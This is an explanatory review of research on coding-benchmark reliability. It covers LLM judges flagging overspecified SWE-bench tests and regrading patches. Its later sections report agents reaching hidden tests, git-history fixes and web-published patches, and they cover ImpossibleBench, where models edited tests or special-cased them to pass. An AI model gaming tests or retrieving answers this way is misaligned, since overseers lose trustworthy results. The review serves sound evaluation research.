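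## Finding overspecified tests automatically and loosening them

The string `"0-0-0"` comes from a 2023 fix to Django's date selector, which lets a visitor choose a year, month and day from three lists. A visitor can also put numbers straight into the web address. In *SelectDateWidget can crash with OverflowError*, Slak reported that entering the year 1234567821345678 this way crashes the server, because Python cannot store a number that large in a date. The report became the SWE-bench Verified task django-16667. Neither Slak nor anyone commenting on the report said what the selector should return instead.

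In Django 2.2, the selector already handled impossible dates such as 31 February by returning the submitted numbers joined with hyphens, with a zero for any part the visitor left blank. If all three parts were blank, it returned `None`. A developer who followed this pattern would return `"1234567821345678-1-1"` for Slak's example and fail the hidden test, which accepts only `"0-0-0"`. The visitor would see no difference, because the same code recognizes only a zero or a four-digit year when it redisplays the form, so both strings leave all three lists with nothing selected.

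Expert reviewers found most of the known cases like this one, at great expense. Aggarwal and Hu used language models to look for them instead, at about seven cents per task.

### Two judges and a four-point scale

The judges were Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. Both received the thought experiment that defines a reasonable fix, and had to decide whether every correct fix by competent developers who had read the task statement would pass the fail-to-pass tests. Each judge first listed everything the tests require of a fix and marked each requirement as settled by the statement, settled by convention or existing code, or open. For each open requirement, it described a reasonable fix that would fail, or explained why none exists. It then scored the task. The examples below come from the judges' instructions.

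| Score | What the tests check | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | What the statement describes | `clear()` leaves items in a queue, and the test checks that the queue is empty |
| 2 | Also what a careful reader would infer | `round_half(2.5)` gives the wrong result, and the test also tries −2.5 |
| 3 | One valid choice among several | The issue asks for a clear error, and the test requires one exact message |
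| 4 | How the author wrote the fix | Saving a name with an emoji crashes, and the test calls a private function and expects "?" |

The strictest check determines a task's score, and one reasonable fix that fails is enough for a 3. Aggarwal and Hu flag a task as overspecified only if both judges give it a 3 or a 4.

The judges read the task statement and the tests, but not the repository or the gold patch. For SWE-bench Pro, they also read the requirements and interface, because solvers receive those.

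### Accuracy on clear cases

Aggarwal and Hu measured the judges' accuracy on tasks already known to be overspecified or sound. They took 112 overspecified tasks from those the 2024 reviewers had rejected, choosing ones where all three developers faulted the tests but found the issue clear. Another 75 were the original versions of SWE-bench Pro tasks that a later project had repaired because their tests were too narrow. The 157 sound tasks came from SWE-bench Verified. All three developers had approved their tests, and at least 90% of the 30 best public submissions had solved each one, with patches that differed from one another.

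They developed the instructions on 138 of these tasks and then ran the judges once on the other 206.

| Judge | Overspecified SWE-bench tasks caught | Overspecified Pro tasks caught | Sound tasks wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both must flag | 65 of 67 | 35 of 45 | 4 of 94 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 alone | 65 of 67 | 35 of 45 | 4 of 94 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol alone | 65 of 67 | 40 of 45 | 17 of 94 |

When both judges had to agree, they caught 89% of the overspecified tasks and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones. This rule corrected for GPT-6.1 Sol flagging too many tasks, but Claude Opus 5.5 alone would have done just as well.

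The judges are also fairly consistent. Rerunning the same instructions on the 138 development tasks changed six flags, and adding the gold patch changed five.

These were easy cases, though, because Aggarwal and Hu chose tasks on which the earlier evidence was clear. Agreement between the judges, measured by Cohen's kappa (1 for perfect agreement, 0 for what chance would produce), was 0.82 on the 206 test tasks but only 0.61 on all of SWE-bench Verified, so ordinary tasks are evidently harder to judge.

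### A quarter of Verified and a third of Pro

The judges flagged 117 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified (23%) and 258 of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro (35%). As in the 2024 review, the count depends heavily on the rule for combining opinions. If one judge's flag had been enough, the count for Verified would have been 204, or 41%.

The measured error rates allow a correction. If a share π of tasks is overspecified, the judges should flag a share of

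0.89π + 0.04(1 − π).

Setting this equal to 0.234 gives π ≈ 0.23, so missed defects and false flags nearly cancel. But if the judges wrongly flag 15% of sound tasks when the cases are less clear, the same calculation gives π ≈ 0.11. Nobody has measured the false-flag rate on ordinary tasks, or on any tasks from SWE-bench Pro.

OpenAI's reviewers found defects of any kind in about 30% of SWE-bench Pro tasks, and Dan and colleagues found unstated requirements in 19%. Both had people check the tasks, and OpenAI's agents could read the repositories. The 35% may therefore include many tasks whose missing details can be found in the code.

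The 30 best public submissions on SWE-bench Verified solved 31% of the flagged tasks on average, compared with 88% of the other tasks. The gap exceeds 50 percentage points in every difficulty band.

| Expected time for the fix | Share of tasks flagged | Flagged tasks solved | Other tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 13% | 41% | 93% |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 25% | 32% | 85% |
| Over 1 hour | 58% | 16% | 68% |

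SPICE, the tool that Oliva and colleagues built to automate the 2024 labeling, separates the tasks much less sharply. Across 250 Verified tasks, the median solve rate among 25 leading systems was 32% on tasks whose tests SPICE labeled inadequate and 44% on those whose tests it labeled adequate.

The solve rate would be low if the tests rejected correct patches, but also if the judges had picked tasks that are hard for some other reason.

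### Regrading 2,186 failed patches

Aggarwal and Hu could tell these explanations apart without running new agents, because the patches from the 30 submissions were already public. If a test rejects correct patches because it requires an unstated detail, removing that requirement should let some of the failed patches pass.

They left out patches that broke a pass-to-pass test, since those patches have other problems. This left 2,186 patches from 108 flagged tasks. On flagged tasks, 90% of the failed patches had broken no pass-to-pass tests, compared with 51% on tasks that neither judge flagged.

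Claude Opus 5.5 then edited the tests. It saw the statement, the tests, the gold patch and both judges' explanations, but none of the patches it was about to affect. Its instructions were to loosen only what the statement leaves open, for instance by checking the type of an error instead of its exact wording, and to decline if it disagreed with the judges. Aggarwal and Hu accepted the edited tests only if they met three conditions:

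- At least one fail-to-pass test still fails on the unfixed code.
- The gold patch passes everything.
- The patches that solved the original task still solve it.

Looser tests let more patches through whether or not the originals were unfair, so Aggarwal and Hu used 79 tasks that neither judge had flagged as a control. They told the model that reviewers had found these tests fine, but that it had to loosen one requirement anyway. In a further run on both groups, they withheld the judges' explanations and let the model decline.

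| Tasks and instructions | Tasks loosened | Failed patches | Patches that then pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, with the judges' explanations | 93 of 108 | 2,186 | 61% |
| Flagged, without the explanations | 82 of 108 | 2,186 | 49% |
| Unflagged, forced to loosen | 76 of 79 | 417 | 29% |
| Unflagged, free to decline | 0 of 79 | 417 | 0% |

The difference between 61% and 29% is probably real, but its size is uncertain, with a 95% interval of 14 to 50 percentage points. Patches for the same task tend to pass or fail together, so the number of tasks matters more than the number of patches. Five unflagged tasks account for 96 of the 120 patches that passed after forced loosening. On the other 74 unflagged tasks, only 8% of the patches that had failed passed after loosening.

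The comparison in which the model could decline to edit is less decisive than it looks, because the model that edited the tests was also one of the two judges. When it made no changes to the 79 unflagged tasks, it was partly repeating its own earlier judgment.

### Patches that pass only the looser tests

In some cases the new grade is clearly right. The task django-11790 asks for the username field on Django's login form to show its maximum length again. The original test requires the stored value to be the integer 255. Many agents stored the text `'255'`, as Django's own text field does, and the web page is identical either way. With the loosened test, 22 of the 23 regraded patches pass.

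The task pylint-4661 is less clear. Its issue is a request for Pylint to stop keeping data in its own folder in the user's home directory and to follow a standard that puts such data in `~/.local/share`. The original test instead requires the system's folder for temporary cached files. All 30 submissions failed that test, but all 30 pass the looser one, which accepts almost any full path containing the word "pylint". A patch that used the issue's folder should pass. But as Aggarwal and Hu point out, the looser test would also accept `/tmp/pylint`, which the issue does not support.

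The safeguards don't prevent this. They ensure that the edited test still rejects the unfixed code and accepts the original solution, but a test can do both and still let wrong patches through. When Aggarwal and Hu inspected some of the patches behind the high pass rate on the five unflagged tasks, they found that in four tasks the patches fixed the reported case but missed a related one. The model had been forced to drop the requirement that covered the related case.

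Even the original tests accept some wrong patches. Yao and colleagues examined 805 patches that had passed in SWE-bench Verified and found that 61 (7.6%) violated a requirement of the task. Patches that pass only after someone has loosened the tests are probably wrong at least as often.

If every changed grade were correct, each of the 30 submissions would pass 33 to 60 more tasks, and 28 of them would change rank. Aggarwal and Hu treat these gains as an upper limit on how many correct solutions the tests reject.

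### Judging without the repository

Unlike a solver, the judges could not search the repository, so they might well flag a task like the Django one about management commands. A straightforward fix passes there because `argparse` produces the required message by itself.

The lack of access can also hide defects. A judge may assume that the project has a convention for some detail when it doesn't, or may not realize that existing code makes the required behaviour unreachable.

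A flag therefore means that the statement leaves a detail unspecified, though the repository may still settle it. The regrading has the same limitation because the model that loosened the tests could not see the repository either. Some of the 61% may be patches that ignored a convention any regular contributor would have followed.

### How other tools treat unstated details

To assess the tests, SPICE uses the gold patch and a map of the repository's main classes and functions, which is more information than the judges had. It still matched the majority of the 2024 developers on only 68.5% of the test labels in a sample of 110 tasks, compared with 87.3% for issue clarity. When Oliva and colleagues checked 48 tasks by hand, they agreed with 60% of its test labels and found that it was often too strict. SPICE used older models, and its scale mixes tests that are too narrow with tests that are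 too broad, so the low figures don't show that access to the repository is useless.

*Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* describes a newer labeller that compares its labels with past human labels and stores the lessons. One lesson is that tests shouldn't impose details the task does not require. Because the labeller learns from human labels, it may also learn the reviewers' habit of faulting tests that require an exact message without checking where the message comes from.

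Wang and colleagues use a stricter rule. They call a fixed value an *unspecified literal* if the test checks for it, the gold patch introduces it as a constant, and the issue does not contain it. In astropy-13033, for example, the reporter asks for an error that names the missing columns, but the test requires one long sentence word for word. The rule correctly excludes the `argparse` case, because the gold patch there does not introduce the message.

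This rule is hard to apply. Wang and colleagues gave the label to only one of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, but the judges gave 78 tasks a score of 3, which covers exact messages and other arbitrary visible choices. The string `"0-0-0"` also seems to fit the rule, assuming the gold patch writes it as a constant, so the count of one is probably too low.

TestJack, the method that Yao and colleagues used to find the 61 wrong patches, writes additional tests for patches that have already passed. These tests must not be overspecified either. *SWE-ABS* also adds tests, and a manual check of all 500 Verified tasks found 53 in which the new tests had copied peculiarities of the gold patch.

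If a new test checks a requirement that the statement only implies, TestJack checks whether at least half of the models met it without being told. If so, it treats the requirement as fair. Otherwise, it attributes the failure to the statement and does not count the patch as wrong. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that models may understand a requirement but skip it because the official tests give no credit for it.

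The opposite error matters more for contamination. A model that remembers the gold patch may meet a requirement that no reader could infer, and TestJack would then count it as inferable. The vote is especially weak on SWE-bench Verified, where Yao and colleagues ran only one model, twice per task.

### Passes on flagged tasks

Aggarwal and Hu face a similar difficulty with their own sound tasks, which they chose partly because agents solve them. The judges flagged four of these tasks in the final run. Each has a test that requires something the statement leaves open, such as an exact error message, the order of a list without duplicates, the shape of an array or a particular internal collection. Nearly all the leading submissions pass anyway.

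Luck can't explain that. If each of 30 submissions had an independent 50% chance of making the required choice, the chance of 27 or more succeeding would be about four in a million. Aggarwal and Hu suggest that agents generally make the choices that the tests expect. The agents could also have remembered the required detail and written the rest themselves. Their patches differ from one another, so they probably didn't all recite the original fix. Judging by their names, at least 12 of the 30 submissions use Claude models, so shared habits and shared training data are both plausible explanations.

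An average submission passes 31% of the flagged tasks, or about 36 of the 117. GPT-5.2's success on 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible is therefore less surprising, although the two sets of tasks are not the same.

The regrading gives some evidence against widespread recall by GPT-5.2. Its submission had 60 patches that failed the original tests but passed the looser ones, more than any other submission. If GPT-5.2 had recalled and used the required details in those tasks, the patches would have passed the original tests. In pylint-4661, where following the issue leads to failure, none of the 30 submissions supplied the required folder, even though the original fix was public.

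Newer models do far better. Claude Opus 5 scored 97.0%, failing only 15 tasks, so it must have passed at least 102 of the 117 flagged tasks, or 87%.

### Asking for the detail directly

Aggarwal and Hu propose a future experiment to separate recall from inference. Researchers would ask models directly for the unstated detail, once with only the issue and once with the repository as well, and compare models released at different times.

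| Answer from the issue alone | Answer with the repository | Likely source of the detail |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Memory, or wording in the issue that suggests the detail |
| Wrong | Right | Inference from the code, or a memory that the code brings back |
| Right | Wrong | Memory or a guess, which the code then overrides |
| Wrong | Wrong | Neither, so a pass on the task needs another explanation |

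The task django-16667 would suit this experiment well. Given only the issue, a model that doesn't remember the fix might suggest `None` or an empty string. Given the repository too, it should be more likely to suggest returning the submitted numbers, as the existing code does. A model that answers `"0-0-0"` both times is almost certainly remembering the fix, because the existing code is a reason to answer differently. The name `get_annotation` would be much weaker evidence of memory, since a model could produce it both times by following ordinary naming conventions.

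Researchers can also compare models whose training data ends before a fix became public with models trained after that date. The earlier models cannot have memorized the fix. If success jumps among the later models, recall is the likely cause, whereas a steady rise with general ability points to better inference. SWE-bench Verified is poorly suited to this comparison because most of its fixes date from before 2023 and every strong coding model is newer. Researchers would need recent tasks with equally arbitrary details.

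Asking a model what the selector should return for an enormous year also reveals that the return value matters, which an agent fixing the crash may never consider. The experiment would show whether a model can supply a detail when asked, which is not quite the same as showing how it passed the task.

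## Passing by reaching the answer or the tests

A solver can also learn an unstated detail by finding the hidden test that requires it. Jain, in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, describes an agent that did this in a 2026 study by Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor. The agent obtained the hidden test files and wrote the error text they required into its patch. Another agent found a web page that displayed the hidden tests and the gold patch. The final score doesn't distinguish these passes from others, but a record of what the agent read and did can expose them.

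### Fixes left in the repository's history

SWE-bench gives an agent the repository as it stood before the fix, but the project's Git history may also contain later changes, including the fix itself. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, by Poolside, a company that trains coding models, explains that the history runs up to the day the benchmark's builders copied the project unless someone cleans it.

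In 2025, SWE-bench users reported that some agents had found fixes this way. The maintainers replied that they had tried to remove the later history and had wrongly believed their code did so. They released corrected environments and estimated that the fault had affected a tiny fraction of runs, mainly by recent models. The estimate was rough, because the original discussion mentions only a quick preliminary search and no automatic way to check older runs.

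CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, searched its own records later that year. It had run five models on 498 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with internet access so they could install software. OpenAI's o3 had solved two tasks after reading a newer version of the code online. Claude Opus 4 had looked at later changes in some repositories, but never at the fix for its own task. CAISI warns that its search tool may have missed cases. If it found them all, internet access added at most 0.4 percentage points to any of these models' scores.

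A larger effect appeared on SWE-bench Multilingual, a related benchmark that covers other programming languages. According to *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026), the code that built the environments removed later history from Python projects but not from projects in other languages. The paper compares eight models on 300 tasks before and after a proper cleanup, and none scored higher afterwards. Claude Opus 4.7 lost 8.0 points, Kimi 2.6 lost 5.0 and Qwen 3.6-flash lost 2.0. Each model ran once under each condition, so chance could explain Qwen's loss of six tasks, but not Opus 4.7's loss of 24.

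SWE-bench Pro had the same fault. In its *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), Poolside writes that all four agent benchmarks it used to some degree let agents find solutions through the history or a web search. Poolside removed the history from the affected environments before running its models. A judge model and human reviewers then checked the runs and found no significant cheating.

### Cursor's audit of 731 runs

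Cursor built an agent to audit 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro, at the model's highest effort setting. For each run, the auditor saw the task statement and everything Opus did, but not whether the run passed. It had to decide whether Opus had retrieved the known fix or worked one out.

The auditor found that Opus 4.8 had copied the fix almost word for word from the public web in 57% of the runs. In another 9%, the model had taken it from the repository's history, because Cursor's copies of the environments predated the cleanup. The model had retrieved the fix in 63% of the successful runs.

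Cursor then closed both routes. It replaced each repository's history with a single starting entry and blocked internet access except to approved sites that supply software packages.

| Benchmark | Model | Score with access open | Score with access closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 (max) | 87.1% | 73.0% |
| SWE-bench Pro | Composer 2.5 | 74.7% | 54.0% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Claude Opus 4.8 (max) | 91.2% | 82.0% |
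| SWE-bench Multilingual | Claude Opus 4.7 (max) | 84.8% | 80.5% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 77.8% | 74.4% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Claude Opus 4.6 (max) | 76.3% | 76.1% |

Composer 2.5, Cursor's own model, had the largest drop in the study. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Opus 4.8 led Opus 4.6 by 14.8 points with access open and by 6.0 points with access closed, so more than half of the apparent progress disappeared.

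Closing access also removes documentation and the project's earlier history, which a programmer would normally consult, and losing these legitimate sources may explain some of the drop. But Opus 4.6 lost less than a point on both benchmarks, so the restrictions can't have made the tasks much harder for every model.

Opus 4.8 also seems to have often retrieved fixes it didn't need. With access open, it passed about 637 tasks on SWE-bench Pro and retrieved the fix in about 401 of them. With access closed, it still passed about 534. Even if all 103 lost passes had depended on a retrieved fix, the model could solve about three quarters of the 401 tasks without one. Similarly, when Dan and colleagues blocked GitHub, about two thirds of the tasks that had passed with copied solutions still passed.

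Closing access also weakens the ceiling argument. OpenAI's agent-assisted review left 531 tasks unflagged, so Opus 4.8 must have solved at least 106 flagged tasks to pass 637 with access open, but only three to pass 534 with access closed. It may well have solved more than three, because it probably failed some unflagged tasks, but the score with access closed is not high enough to suggest memorization by itself.

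How often agents look for the fix also depends on the situation. Jain reports more attempts to find it when the prompt told the model to keep working without stopping. In one task, an agent tried to reproduce a 2019 bug with the copy of the program installed on the machine. That copy was newer than the fix, so the bug did not appear. The agent concluded that someone had already fixed the bug and went looking for the fix.

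Claude Opus 5 did this much less often on the repaired version of SWE-bench Pro. Dan and colleagues found that, with the network open, it contacted code-hosting sites in 32 of 642 runs and downloaded the task's own repository in 25. The repaired instructions include more of what the tests require, which may have reduced the need to search, but the model and prompt also differed from Cursor's.

### Tests that contradict the statement

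Researchers have to inspect a run to tell whether a pass on an ordinary benchmark was honest. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) tried to remove this uncertainty by changing the tests so that no honest solution could pass. They used 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 103 from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems.

The researchers made two versions of each task. In the *one-off* version, a language model changed one expected value, so a test might require 5 from a function that should return 4. In the *conflicting* version, the model kept the original check and added one that contradicts it, so the tests require both 4 and 5. For the SWE-bench tasks, the researchers kept a change only if the gold patch and an empty patch both failed.

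Unlike ordinary SWE-bench solvers, the agents could read and edit the tests. They could submit up to ten times and learned which tests had failed. Their instructions told them to follow the task statement, leave the tests alone and stop if the tests were wrong. Zhong and colleagues counted every pass as cheating.

GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones. On the conflicting tasks, Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50% and o3 passed 49%. Models passed the contest problems far less often, and GPT-5 passed only 2.9% of the one-off versions. More capable models generally cheated more, although Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

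Claude models mostly edited the tests on the conflicting tasks. OpenAI's models also wrote code that detected the test and returned the expected result, or counted calls so that the same input could produce two different results. In one task, GPT-5 created an object that compared as equal to any text.

Prompt wording strongly affected how often models passed the conflicting versions of the contest problems. With a loose prompt that asked the model to implement the function and leave the tests unchanged, GPT-5 and o3 each passed more than 85% of them. The strictest prompt reduced this to 1% for GPT-5 and 33% for o3. Wording mattered less on SWE-bench tasks, where GPT-5 passed 66% of the conflicting tasks with a looser prompt and 54% with the strict one.

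Letting the agents end the task by asking for human help helped more there. GPT-5's rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but Claude Opus 4.1's fell much less. Many of the OpenAI models' passes therefore seem to have come from pressure to submit something that worked.

### How impossible the tasks are

Some of these tasks may allow an honest pass. Suppose the statement doesn't specify the wording of an error message, and the altered test requires different wording from the original. The task passes the researchers' check because the gold patch fails, but the new test doesn't contradict the statement. An agent that reads the test and uses its wording can therefore pass without breaking any instruction.

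Such cases can't explain most of GPT-5's 76%. Aggarwal and Hu's judges flagged 23% of SWE-bench Verified tasks as overspecified, and an altered value would not always involve a detail the task statement leaves open. The conflicting version should avoid the problem because its tests contradict each other regardless of what the statement leaves open.

Even there, a single error message could satisfy the altered tests in one published example, an Astropy task. The task concerns an error that wrongly reports the property `prop` as missing when the missing attribute is `random_attr`. The altered tests require the message to match both "random_attr" and "prop". Pytest, the tool that runs them, looks for each text anywhere in the message, so a message naming both the missing attribute and the property that tried to access it would pass. Some users would find such a message helpful.

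When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, the pass rate fell almost to zero, so honest solutions rarely pass by accident. They report that most of the remaining passes seemed to come from solutions general enough to handle unexpected tests.

The tests for a naturally underspecified task accept the original fix, so a solver that has memorized the fix can pass without seeing the tests. The same fix fails on an altered task. In the likelihood argument, an honest solver's chance of passing is close to zero on most altered tasks, but on an underspecified task it may be 2% or 90%.

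The rates in *ImpossibleBench* measure what agents do when they can see the tests, so they do not estimate how many SWE-bench passes came from test access. The closest natural equivalent to its tasks is the Flipt task in SWE-bench Pro, whose hidden tests require solutions to reproduce the original developer's bug, but a solver could do that from memory without seeing the tests.

In newer studies, researchers plant a shortcut and check whether the agent takes it. In *CheatBench* (2026), GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro found fewer planted clues than newer models and acted on fewer of those they found. The comparison covers tasks such as creative writing and protein design. This result fits Cursor's finding that newer models retrieve more fixes, though Jain saw no similar increase among GPT models.

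### Telling access from memory

The record of the run is the first thing to check. If an agent opened the gold patch and then wrote the same helper function, there is little need to speculate about its training data. But agents have good reasons to read a project's history. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) describes a case in which a bug report suggested that an old fault had returned. The agent found the earlier fix in the history and followed it almost line by line, which the paper calls a reasonable strategy that any developer would use.

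*FrogNano* (2026), a paper on training a small coding agent, gives rules for such cases. Reading code from before the task's starting point is legitimate, but reading a later change that addresses the same issue in the same files is a leak. If the text of the gold patch already appears elsewhere in the starting code, an agent that copies it has not reached anything hidden. If an agent searches for the issue's number hoping to find the hidden test, the search shows only what the agent was trying to do, because the test isn't there yet.

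Automatic auditors make mistakes with these distinctions. The two Claude models that Zhong and colleagues tested as monitors caught only 42% to 65% of the cheating on altered SWE-bench tasks. In one run the monitors missed, the agent justified following the altered test as "backward compatibility". Cursor doesn't report how often its auditor was right, so the change in scores is firmer evidence than the 63%.

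Rerunning the task without network access or later history is more decisive. Both have to be removed because either can lead to the same fix. Telling the model not to look is not enough. *ProgramBench* (2026), a benchmark in which models rebuild whole programs, told models that cheating was forbidden but left the internet open. Judges still flagged 20% to 36% of tasks for the three stronger models, mostly for looking up source code.

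Agents can also pass because of changes they made to the grading environment. Dan and colleagues found that some agents, unable to download a library, built a fake one outside their patch. Their solutions passed in the agents' own environment but failed when the researchers applied the patch to a clean copy. A rerun should therefore grade the patch in a fresh environment.

Closing access removes what an agent could find but leaves what it remembers. Using tasks newer than the model does the reverse, because CAISI points out that an agent can look up a fix that appeared after its training. Combining the two gives four conditions:

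| Tasks | Access open | Access closed |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed before the model's training data ends | Skill, memory and access | Skill and memory |
| Fixed after the model's training data ends | Skill and access | Skill |

"Skill" here includes guessing and inference from the code. Comparing the columns estimates the effect of access, and this is the easier comparison because the same tasks can appear in both columns. Comparing the rows estimates the effect of memory if the tasks are otherwise similar, but the comparisons of old and new issues showed that matching tasks is difficult.

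Luck also changes results between runs. Dan and colleagues cite a test of SWE-Bench ProVerified in which 186 of one model's passes became failures after leaks were blocked, while 15 failures became passes. If luck alone would have produced about 15 changes each way, roughly 171 of the lost passes depended on the leaks.

Rerunning a single underspecified task without access to the answer can show whether an agent needed that access to produce the required detail. Suppose an agent reads Pylint's later code, writes `get_annotation` and passes. If repeated runs without access produce a different name each time, the first pass almost certainly depended on access. If they keep producing `get_annotation`, access was unnecessary, though the reruns can't show whether the agent remembered the name or followed a naming convention.

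A model that looks up the fix and then passes may still have remembered it. If its memory was vague, as GPT-5.2's was of `edit_only`, it might have looked up the fix to confirm it. The rerun shows whether the model needed the lookup.

### When a pass earns a reward

Developers also use tasks like these for *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts a task many times and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward. If the model is rewarded for passing the tests, training reinforces looking up the answer or recalling it from memory, just as it reinforces solving the task honestly. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a paper on rewards for coding agents, lists shortcuts that can earn a pass, including retrieving a published solution and searching the repository's history for a later fix.

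Overspecified tests make this worse. In an invented example, a model makes 16 attempts at a task whose test requires an arbitrary name. Fifteen attempts repair the fault under other names and fail. One finds the original fix and passes. A common training method compares each attempt's reward with the average, which here is 1/16, or about 0.06. The lookup therefore receives a score of

1 − 0.06 = 0.94,

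and each correct repair receives −0.06. Training makes the lookup more likely and the honest repairs less likely. If all 16 attempts had failed, every score would be zero and the model would have learned nothing from the task.

If the model can't reach the answer or the tests, the one successful attempt might come from memory or a lucky guess, and training would reinforce recall or guessing instead. When the required name follows the project's conventions, the reward may teach something useful, since real maintainers also expect contributors to follow conventions.

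One of SWE-bench's maintainers suggested that this kind of training might explain why recent models had begun to find fixes in the history. Cursor measured larger gaps for newer Claude models, which is consistent with that explanation, but more capable models would also be better at searching even if training had never rewarded it.

Tests can also have the opposite problem and accept wrong solutions. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) found incorrect patches that pass the tests for 28.5% of 49 tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified and 25% of 20 tasks from R2E-Gym, a training collection. Loosening an overspecified test so that it stops rejecting correct solutions can therefore lead to rewarding wrong ones.

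Builders of training sets could screen out faulty tasks. *SpecGuard* (2026) tries to detect conflicts between a task's statement and its tests before any agent starts work, in some cases with a proof in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. It uses the 349 one-off tasks from *ImpossibleBench*. But looking for contradictions would not necessarily catch an underspecified task, because a test for `get_annotation` contradicts nothing in the statement.

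Builders could also keep some faulty tasks out of training and use them to detect cheating. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) marks hidden solutions and tests so that every alarm means an agent accessed them, although it may miss other kinds of cheating. Passing an underspecified task doesn't guarantee such access, so builders need the record of the run as well as the result.
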